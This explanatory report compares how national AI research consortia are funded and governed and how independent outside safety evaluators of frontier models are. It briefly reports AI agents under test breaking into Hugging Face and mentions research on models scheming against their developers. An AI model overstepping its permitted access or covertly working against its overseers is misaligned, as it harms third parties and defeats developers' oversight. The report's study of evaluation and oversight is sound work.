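# Publicly funded national AI research consortia and independent safety and evaluation research

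## What these consortia are and why independent testing of AI is in demand

A national AI research consortium is a network of universities or public laboratories that runs a shared programme or shared facilities for AI research, mostly on money from a state or region. Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have built such networks since 2015. Their members publish papers, train doctoral students and work with local industry. The most capable AI models, however, come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, which specialists call frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" when its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

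Public researchers who study how such models fail are therefore usually working on models that someone else owns. How well they can do this depends on what the owner lets them see, who pays them, and whether they may publish what they find.

Safety research is the study of how AI systems fail, cause harm or act in ways their operators did not intend, and of how to prevent these problems. For example, Apollo Research, a British evaluator, worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit, times skilled people on computer tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long jobs on a computer by themselves. It then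 reports how long a task the agents can manage. In the first such study, summarised in METR's *Why donate?*, that length had doubled about every seven months for six years.

People disagree about how much "safety" covers. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, follows the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, and limits the term to risks from systems at or beyond the current state of the art. Others include weaker systems, and some include ethics and bias. A university group that studies bias in hiring software does safety research only under the broad definition, so any count of a consortium's safety output depends on which definition one uses. The definition above is the broad one.

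### Who tests the models now

Developers do most of the testing of AI models. Before a release, a company's staff measure what the model can do and publish a summary in a document called a system card. Outsiders take part by invitation. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023.

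A few small private evaluators do much of the testing that AI developers invite. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. In 2024 it received $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from contributions, and spent $8.2 million, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Apollo Research (2026) left its charitable sponsor in January to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, and has set up a team to build monitoring products. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Transluce, a research laboratory, also assess models for developers.

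These groups can field only small teams. In the autumn of 2026 METR had six people working inside Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six that would spend four months inside OpenAI.

State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) also test models before release, by agreement with the developers. University researchers usually test from outside. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can.

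METR's record shows how much independent testing depends on the model owner's consent. Its list of model assessments has fifteen entries between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR marks twelve of them as partnerships with the company. It did the other three with no company involvement. All three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters.

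### Why outsiders' tests are in demand

AI developers earn money by releasing models and also judge whether those models are safe to release. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to meet a launch date. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves."

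Outside tests would be useful even if every company had perfect motives, because colleagues share assumptions and miss the same things. An outsider with access to several companies' models can also compare them, which no single developer can do.

There is some evidence that such tests change products. Brundage and colleagues cite faults that UK AISI and the American institute found in pre-deployment tests and that the developers then fixed. Those cases show that outsiders can find faults, but not how often they miss them. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which have a professional stake in the demand for audits. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has no such stake, and it also wrote in 2025 that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and add expertise.

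Events in 2026 made the demand for independent testing political. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated, and according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

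Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outside evaluators need access earlier in development. They have usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release, but the break-in arose much earlier. A model can do damage while only the company's staff use it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by querying the model. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, but its point about timing still holds.

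In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of "employee-like access". The access the evaluators then received is the best available example of partial independence, and it comes up again below.

People also disagree about whether the state should do this testing. Brundage and colleagues think that most governments would struggle to hire and keep the specialists, and they don't want one institution to hold all the oversight power. They want private auditors under public supervision, as in financial accounting. Their proposal doesn't settle what university networks could add. University researchers have no model to sell and draw much of their pay from public funds, but most of them lack the access to models that makes METR's reports useful.

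### Four kinds of consortium, and the government institutes beside them

The best-known form of consortium is the national institute or network of institutes. Canada has three: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, coordinates them under the federal AI strategy. Many of the institutes' researchers hold ordinary university posts.

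A university competence centre is narrower. One or two universities run it, and government funds them to build expertise in a field over many years. In the Munich Center for Machine Learning, the city's two large universities work together with funding from the German federal government and Bavaria.

An agency can also convene a membership consortium, whose members bring their own staff and expertise to the agency's programme. The US standards agency NIST did this for AI safety in 2024, and CSIS counted over 200 companies, universities and civil society groups in the consortium that autumn. Finally, universities can share computers. In New York's Empire AI consortium, public and private universities use one computing centre in Buffalo, which the state and private donors helped to pay for.

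The benefits of membership vary considerably. Mila and the Munich centre can use their grants to hire people, Empire AI gives its members computer time, and members of the NIST consortium mainly get a chance to influence guidance.

Government AI institutes differ from these consortia because they are part of the state. UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American institute to NIST. A minister can decide to redirect such an institute, whereas a university network also answers to its members. The distinction is less clear in some countries. For example, France entered the field through an evaluation programme that two public laboratories run together, and Singapore built its institute from a digital trust centre it founded in 2022.

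### From national strategies to security institutes

Britain opened the Alan Turing Institute in 2015. Canada adopted what many call the first national AI strategy in 2017, with C$125 million and three institutes, and China published its own development plan the same year. France and Germany followed with strategies in 2018, and in 2020 the US National Science Foundation and its partners named the first seven National AI Research Institutes. These programmes mainly aimed to strengthen research, train people and promote economic growth. Safety risks involving loss of control or weapons received little attention because there was little reason to worry about them with the models of the time.

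Several governments acted soon after ChatGPT's release. Britain set up a taskforce in April 2023, and at the November summit Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. Their budgets varied widely. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) lists over £100 million for the British institute, €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office, and $10 million for the American institute for 2024/25, not much more than METR spent in 2024.

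In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and presented the change as a move away from regulation. The institutes' international network, which has ten members, also dropped "AI Safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to "supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI", and UK AISI (2026) describes them in much the same words.

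The new names may signal less of a change than they suggest. In 2024, before the renaming, the first director of the American institute told CSIS that safety promotes trust and trust promotes adoption. The British change did narrow the subject, though, and universities that apply for an institute's funding have to take that into account.

### Five tests of independence

Independence means freedom from the organisation under study. An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask five questions about any institute.

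| Test | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Money | Who pays, and could the payer stop paying because of an unwelcome finding? |
| Agenda | Who chose the research question, and who could have ruled it out? |
| Access | Which models, records and people can the researchers reach, and who can refuse them? |
| Staff | Do the researchers hold shares in the organisation, or come from it, or hope for a job there? |
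| Right to publish | Can anyone outside the team stop, delay or edit the results? |

METR does well on financial independence. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. UK AISI is among its donors. METR's founder still wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Donations are also an unreliable way to fund a whole field. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund.

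Outside assessors find it harder to keep control of the agenda. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own internal tests. Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's assessors, will publish its findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work.

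Access varies even between two companies that made similar promises. At Anthropic, METR's staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, in an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors may ask to speak to more people. The commentator Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds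 Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

Staff ties to developers are less visible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These rules do little about competition for staff. METR's founder wrote that it has to compete with developers for the same researchers while the developers' pay offers soar, and anyone it cannot afford may end up working for a company it assesses.

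The hardest bargaining was over the right to publish. A Reuters report, which The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, cited two people who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

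## How the money is raised and what conditions it carries

Governments usually combine core funding and project funding to pay for research. Core funding goes to an institution, which uses it to run itself and choose its own projects. Project funding pays for a stated piece of work over a fixed time, usually after a competition. Core funding ought to be better for independence, because researchers who don't have to reapply every few years can risk displeasing people. Canada, Germany, the United States and Norway have each mixed the two differently, and the budget fights of 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on whether the mix matters.

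### Canada: two channels to three institutes

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, runs the national AI strategy. It signs contribution agreements with the organisations that do the work, and they report to it on spending and results. In the first phase, CIFAR led the work on research talent. Since 2021 the three institutes have drawn on two separate funding channels, described in ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

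Research money still goes through CIFAR, which has C$208 million for the ten years to 2030–31. CIFAR uses it to appoint professors as Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and to maintain research and training at the institutes. The ministry also pays the institutes directly to help businesses adopt AI and to turn research into products. Each institute could receive up to C$20 million over the five years to 2025–26, and in 2024 the government added C$24 million for the three together over three years from 2025–26. A professor at Mila who wants to study how models fail is therefore more likely to get funding through a chair than from the ministry's payments to Mila.

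Chairs get five years of funding that they can spend flexibly. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) reported 42 new and renewed appointments that May. The C$24 million comes to about C$570,000 per chair, or C$114,000 a year if each runs for five years. Interviewees in ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) said the flexible funding allowed quick changes of research topic, and gave AI safety as an example. In a survey for the same evaluation, 42% of chairs said that their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support. That figure is probably too high, because they were rating a programme that funds them.

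The ministry mostly reviews things it can count, with targets for publications, graduates, partnerships, training, and the share of partner companies that report new or improved products. Another target was two projects a year on what AI means for society, and the institutes ran between 14 and 25. None of the targets in the review concerns safety research as such. The evaluators also found that work with other countries on responsible AI had become essential but was not in the strategy's budget, so CIFAR and the institutes were paying for it out of their own funds.

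Ottawa also expects the institutes to find half their revenue elsewhere. Vector reached 52%, Mila 53% and Amii 47%. These figures include provincial money and fees for services as well as industry contributions, so they don't show how much companies pay. Private sources supplied 23% of revenue across all the organizations the strategy funds, including business clusters that have to match federal money. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave Amii $5 million for AI teaching, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. An institute that has to raise half its income has a reason to stay on good terms with companies. The evaluators did not ask whether this has changed what anyone studies, so the effect is unknown.

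### Germany: from projects to permanent centres

The German university centres began with project funding. The federal research ministry set aside €64 million for them for 2019 to 2022 and later doubled that amount, according to a release on the science news service idw. In November 2020 the federal government and five states agreed to replace these grants with joint core funding, known in Germany as institutional funding. The agreement took effect on 1 July 2022, and the funding totals €100 million a year, according to idw.

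The money supports BIFOLD in Berlin, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, the Tübingen AI Center, the Lamarr Institute in North Rhine-Westphalia, and ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig. A sixth member of the national network, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), kept its separate funding arrangements.

In Tübingen, for example, the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems run the centre together. The federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg each pay about €10 million a year, and the state science ministry's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) puts the total at just under €20 million. The centre doesn't have to win a new competition to keep its staff. TU Dortmund, a partner in the Lamarr Institute, calls the five centres permanent institutions.

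The Tübingen centre is permanent in the sense that it has no closing date, but the two governments promised their €10 million a year "initially until 2028", according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a portal for the state's health industry. They will have to agree on the sum again.

The governments have not announced any share of this money for safety research. Tübingen's researchers work under the motto "Machine Learning in the World", on subjects that, according to idw, range from new learning methods and causal inference to how intelligent systems fit into society. Private funding worth €100 million also supports the centre. Researchers there could take up AI safety without asking a ministry, but the centre's funding does not depend on their doing so. When the funding began, Baden-Württemberg's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, justified it by the need to attract top researchers and compete with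 China and the United States.

### The United States: five-year institutes on yearly budgets

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started its National AI Research Institutes programme in the 2019 fiscal year. The NSF publishes a call on chosen themes, outside scientists review the proposals, and the winning teams receive an award that has typically been about $20 million over five years. A team that wants to continue after that has to compete again. Companies and other federal agencies help to pay.

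NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists 22 institutes in 2025, with 334 academic institutions and 521 other partners. NSF estimates that the institutes received $41 million from other sources, but it doesn't separate companies from other agencies. If each institute receives about $4 million a year, the programme costs about $88 million a year, or 9% of the $965 million NSF put into AI in fiscal year 2025.

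Only one of the 22 institutes has trustworthy AI in its name. The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, studies how to give people affected by AI systems a say in how those systems are designed and governed. That is safety research under the broad definition, but most of it would fall outside a definition limited to the most advanced models. Two others do related work, one at the University of California, Santa Barbara on AI agents for cyber defence and one at Carnegie Mellon on decisions that affect society. Five institutes work on education.

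For the 2027 fiscal year, NSF plans to direct new investment in the institutes towards AI for science and the overlap of AI and quantum technology. AI interpretability, control and robustness remain on its longer list of basic research subjects. Safety researchers can still apply for grants, but the next round of institutes will probably favour other fields.

### Norway: one competition with set themes

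In the summer of 2023 the Norwegian government set aside at least one billion kroner for AI research, known as "the AI billion". The board of the Research Council of Norway, the national funding agency, then decided to spend up to NOK 850 million of it on four to six AI research centres, each funded for five years, according to the council's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024). The council announced six winners in June 2025.

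The Research Council of Norway's call, *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)*, sets conditions beyond scientific quality. Each centre must study general questions whose answers are useful to organisations outside the partnership, which makes it harder for a company to join a centre and use it as a contract laboratory. Together, the centres must also cover three tracks, one of which is AI's effect on society, including democracy, privacy and jobs. The council could therefore ensure that somebody studied these effects, which neither the Canadian nor the German design guarantees.

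The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI (TRUST) is based at the University of Oslo and has 77 partners, according to DHIS2's *HISP Centre researchers are part of new Norwegian national centre* (2025). It brings together computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers, who will test their results in fields such as health care, transport and public administration, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI*. As part of TRUST, the foreign policy institute NUPI will study how democracies respond to disinformation and how states and corporations use AI to gain power.

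A second centre, SURE-AI, is closer to technical safety. Its leader works at the research institute Simula, and its researchers want to build algorithms that avoid risk, with guarantees about how they will perform under realistic conditions. This work concerns systems the centre builds itself, and nothing in this description involves testing the large commercial models.

Companies take part as partners, but the Research Council of Norway has not published what share of the cost they pay. The council lists the oil company Aker BP, the aluminium producer Hydro and Kongsberg Maritime among the partners of the Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions, which the university NTNU and the research organisation SINTEF lead. Because these firms use AI but don't train frontier models, they have little reason to object if a centre finds fault with a model from OpenAI or Google. They can, however, steer its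 research towards industrial problems.

### The sums side by side

The table shows the four designs. Canada's yearly figure is the sum of the C$20.8 million that goes to CIFAR and the C$12 million that went to the institutes until 2025–26. The US figures are based on the typical award.

| | Canada: Amii, Mila, Vector | Germany: five university centres | United States: 22 NSF institutes | Norway: six AI centres |
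|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | ISED; CIFAR appoints the chairs | Federal government and the host state | NSF, after peer review | Research Council of Norway, after a competition |
| Public total | C$208M to CIFAR, C$60M to the institutes | No fixed total | About $20M per institute | Up to NOK 850M |
| Years | 2021–31 for CIFAR, 2021–26 for the institutes | From July 2022; Tübingen's sum runs "initially until 2028" | About five per award | Five |
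| Public money per year | C$32.8M | €100M | About $88M | NOK 170M |
| Company money | Not separated; about half of the institutes' revenue is non-federal | Not stated; Tübingen has a private source worth €100M | Not separated; $41M in 2025 from all sources outside NSF | Companies are partners; share not stated |
| For safety or trustworthy AI | No set share; chairs may choose it | No set share announced | TRAILS, one institute of 22 | TRUST, one centre of six |
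| At the end | New agreement with the ministry | Governments settle the sum again | New competition | No later money promised |

Population changes the ranking. Dividing the yearly sums by rounded populations, and converting at about C$1.60, $1.15 and NOK 11.5 to the euro, gives:

- Norway: NOK 170 million ÷ 5.6 million people = NOK 30, or about €2.60 each
- Germany: €100 million ÷ 83.5 million people = €1.20 each
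- Canada: C$32.8 million ÷ 41 million people = C$0.80, or about €0.50 each
- United States: $88 million ÷ 340 million people = $0.26, or about €0.23 each

These figures cover only the networks, and the ranking would change if other public AI funding were included. Canadian provinces also fund their institutes, and NSF's whole AI budget comes to $2.84 per American. Norway ranks first partly because a small country has fewer people to share the cost of whole research centres.

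UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world*. That is £400 million a year, or about £5.80 per inhabitant. The total is 4% of the £38.6 billion in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. The money covers businesses, computers and training as well as universities. UKRI also funds the Alan Turing Institute, which has a £100 million award.

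Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of UKRI's six priorities, but UKRI has not said how much it will spend on it. It has specified up to £137 million for AI in scientific discovery, up to £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer, which together make up about a quarter of the £1.6 billion. Nobody outside UKRI can tell how much will go to safety until it makes the awards.

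Even the best-funded German centre, Tübingen, has far less money than a frontier developer. Press reports in September 2024 put OpenAI's expected revenue for that year at $3.7 billion and its expected loss at about $5 billion, which implies spending of about $8.7 billion. At that rate, OpenAI was spending nearly 400 times Tübingen's €20 million (about $23 million) a year. An average Norwegian centre's yearly budget, about NOK 28 million or $2.8 million, would have covered just under three hours of OpenAI's spending.

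No public centre could train a competing frontier model on such a budget, but testing someone else's model costs far less. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about twice what an NSF institute receives in a year and a little over a third of Tübingen's budget. The German centres, at least, could afford a group of METR's size, though it would need access to the models.

### Does permanent money protect unpopular research?

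In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget to $3.9 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, 56.9% below the previous level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The request kept existing funding for AI and quantum research, as Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported. Congress largely refused the cuts and gave NSF about $8.75 billion.

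In April 2026 the administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget, and FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 55%. Unlike the previous request, this one also cuts AI. NSF's planned AI spending would fall 32%, from $965 million in the 2025 fiscal year to $655 million, which is still a smaller cut than most of the agency faces. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the administration expects to make significantly fewer awards. Congress decides the final amounts, so the request shows the administration's priorities more than it predicts spending.

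Grant cancellations did more damage than the proposed budget cuts. Science agencies cancelled thousands of grants in fiscal year 2025, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026), and by spring 2026 NSF was making awards even more slowly than in 2025. New awards and competitive renewals had dropped most, and an AI institute needs a competitive renewal to continue after its five-year term. Congress had protected NSF's total budget, but that did not prevent the cancellation of individual grants or ensure that renewals were approved.

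In April 2025 NSF announced that it would stop supporting research meant to combat misinformation, because it considered such work a threat to free speech, and it ended existing awards on the subject. Two months later Norway chose TRUST, whose programme includes disinformation. Both countries were funding research for fixed terms, so the difference came from what each government wanted to fund, not from the length of the grants.

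Canada's experience is more favourable to long-term funding, because CIFAR's ten-year agreement kept researchers funded through a gap that the institutes' five-year agreements did not cover. The five-year agreements were due to end in March 2026, and the federal budget of autumn 2025 did not renew them, according to the Saskatchewan news site paNOW. The C$24 million from 2024 left the institutes with a smaller income, about C$8 million a year between them. CIFAR's money was unaffected, and CIFAR was still appointing chairs in May 2026, before the government had announced its new strategy.

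The institutes and CIFAR had asked Ottawa for C$434 million, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*. The new strategy, released in June 2026, raises the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200 and gives the three institutes C$130 million for commercialisation, telling them they "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies". The government promised another C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which funds university research of its own, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. In Mila's *Canada’s National AI Strategy*, the institute's scientific director welcomed the chairs and mentioned its AI Safety Studio, but the new money that goes directly to Mila is for commercialisation.

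The Canadian chairs who moved into AI safety did so while their government was setting up a safety institute. They needed flexible money to change subject quickly, but since they did not need protection, their case does not show that secure funding protects unpopular work. A better test would be a chair who repeatedly published results that embarrassed a minister or a large sponsor and still won renewal. The ministry's review includes no such example.

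Germany offers less evidence, because no German government has tried to halve its science budget since the centres became permanent. The design should help in principle, because two governments share the cost, staff don't depend on the next call for proposals, and a director can let someone pursue an unfashionable question for years. But the director can also drop the question, and the ministry would have no grounds to complain. Permanent funding protects researchers already doing unpopular work but doesn't give others a reason to start.

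TRAILS and TRUST, which fill the places reserved for trustworthy AI, both came out of competitions for fixed-term funding. A government can commission safety research this way, but a later government can let it lapse. The obvious remedy would be to hold a competition for a safety centre and then fund the winner permanently. Germany gave permanent funding to all five of its centres after they started on project grants, but it chose them for machine learning in general. None of the four countries has yet given a safety centre permanent funding in this way.

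## Who sets the research agenda

People who pay for research usually get some say over its subject. Members of a charity can hold seats on its board. Funders can attach conditions to a grant and appoint a panel to check that they are met. An agency can write its priorities into a contract that every partner signs. A minister with no legal power over an institute can still put pressure on it by mentioning the next budget in a letter to its chair.

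The Alan Turing Institute in London has faced pressure from its founders, its funder and a minister within three years, and much of this is on the public record. NIST's AI safety consortium worked by contract, and NIST has published far less about it.

### The Turing Institute and its founders' vetoes

The Turing Institute opened in 2015 as a charity, after a recommendation from the Council for Science and Technology. Its legal members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. It began with data science and took on AI in 2017. More than a dozen universities were backing it by 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024), but the founders had special rights.

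Those rights came from a joint venture agreement that the founders signed in 2015. According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the agreement drew the trustees into operational decisions and gave each of them a veto, which sometimes made change slow and difficult. The universities had put in money at the start and could still block changes, although they no longer contributed to core funding, which came from the research council.

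EPSRC had appointed seven outside reviewers, chaired by the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University. Two came from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The reviewers admired much of the institute's work but called its governance structure "now a hindrance" to its national role. They wanted a broader board on which nobody had a veto, and an institute "unbeholden to either corporate or other vested interests".

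The panel turned these criticisms into conditions for further core funding from EPSRC. The institute first had to agree a new constitution, a clearer strategy, an implementation plan and a five-year financial plan, or at least a timetable for them. The reviewers also demanded that EPSRC pay at least £15 million a year under a multi-year settlement, because its recent one-year grants had kept the institute from planning ahead.

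The institute adopted its new constitution in February 2024. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), each founder can still have one trustee, but the founder only proposes a shortlist, from which the board chooses. There must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' trustees. The chair is independent and has the casting vote. EPSRC's £100 million award followed in May 2024 and runs for five years, rising from £18 million a year to £22 million.

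The reform moved power from the universities to trustees who needed EPSRC's money. EPSRC was a member of the charity, paid its core costs, commissioned the review and judged whether the institute had met the conditions. It supplied £20.3 million of the institute's £49 million income in 2024–25. The next largest source, at £14.4 million (29%), was a subsidiary that handles the partnership with the defence and security services. Defence was therefore already a large part of the institute's business before any minister asked it to do more.

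### Fewer projects, then a different subject

In March 2023 the institute published a strategy called Turing 2.0, with three "grand challenges" in defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. The 2023 panel supported the choice but could not tell which existing projects would stop. Managers then reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wrote that the decisions did not reflect on the quality of the work. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership.

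The Alan Turing Institute decided on the 78 project closures before the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to it in July, although Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes them to his letter. The institute dates the decisions to the financial year that ended in March 2025, and its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said in April that it would take forward just 22 of 104 projects, according to BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025). The funder's conditions and the institute's managers had cut the number of projects before Kyle tried to change what they were about.

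Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, that defence and national security should form a core of its activities and that its other work "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus". He also suggested overhauling the leadership team. The Guardian's Dan Milmo, who saw the letter, took it to imply that health and the environment would be downgraded.

The trustees set the institute's strategy. Kyle was not a trustee, but he had influence through government funding. He wrote that further government investment would depend on delivery of his vision, and he raised the possibility of reviewing the longer-term funding arrangement the following year. The institute was only 15 months into a five-year grant, which EPSRC's panel had recommended so that the institute could plan with confidence. A minister could still unsettle those plans with a single letter because the institute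 would need another grant afterwards.

Gurr promised to "step up at a time of national need" but argued that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. The institute would continue environmental and health work where it suited "the government's missions and the interests of our philanthropic and private funders", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*. Private funders thus gave the trustees a reason to keep some civilian research, although those funders' interests would partly determine which research continued.

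Innes resigned at the end of August. How much Kyle's letter contributed is unclear, because staff had also complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, that the leadership was misusing public funds and had created a toxic workplace. Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reports that two long-standing professors and the new chief technology officer had left in the preceding months.

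In September the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that the government was working with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute to deliver the secretary of state's vision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). This was an unusually direct role for a minister, because UKRI exists partly to keep ministers at a distance from individual research decisions. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reported that by late October the institute had a new programme, with a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks, and that a former RAF air commodore was advising its board on defence.

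UKRI published its mid-term review of the institute in April 2026. The reviewers found scientific excellence but judged that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They made five main recommendations:

- a single-purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
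- stronger and more transparent governance and priority-setting
- a return to external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with important stakeholders, including seats on the board
- a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC

The first recommendation goes further than Kyle's letter. The panel wanted the institute to have one purpose, and the institute had to justify a portfolio of three grand challenges that reviewers for the same funder had endorsed less than three years earlier.

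The recommendation on scientific advice points to a weakness in how the institute made its cuts. In 2023 it had an advisory group for science and innovation. Its 2024–25 annual report lists only a Strategic Partners Board among its other advisory groups. The institute seems to have closed most of its projects and turned towards defence when few outside scientists had a formal role in questioning those choices.

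Shortly before the review came out, Gurr left to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*. Girolami had been acting chief executive, and George Williamson was due to take over in May. He had until September to produce a plan with UKRI, which would then have it independently assessed. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right track. This is good for its funding, but it is too early to know whether the narrower programme will produce better research.

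### What happened to ethics, safety and health

Ethics was one of the old institute's successes. Its researchers published guidance on AI ethics in 2019 that a dozen government departments put into practice, and a guide to explaining decisions made with AI followed in 2020. In 2022 the institute became a core partner in the AI Standards Hub. EPSRC's 2023 panel wanted the institute to build the ethics team's findings into every research programme and to lead nationally on responsible AI. The panel also warned that defence partnerships might conflict with responsible innovation.

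Ethics has no separate mission in the new programme. The closest equivalent is a "Digital Society and Policy" function, which responds to requests and which the institute was still developing in 2025. Researchers can do useful ethics research this way, but the government departments that ask for help choose most of the questions. In the year to March 2025, the institute set aside £3 million for its new challenge-led programmes, while its reserve for safe and ethical AI fell from £0.8 million to £0.6 million.

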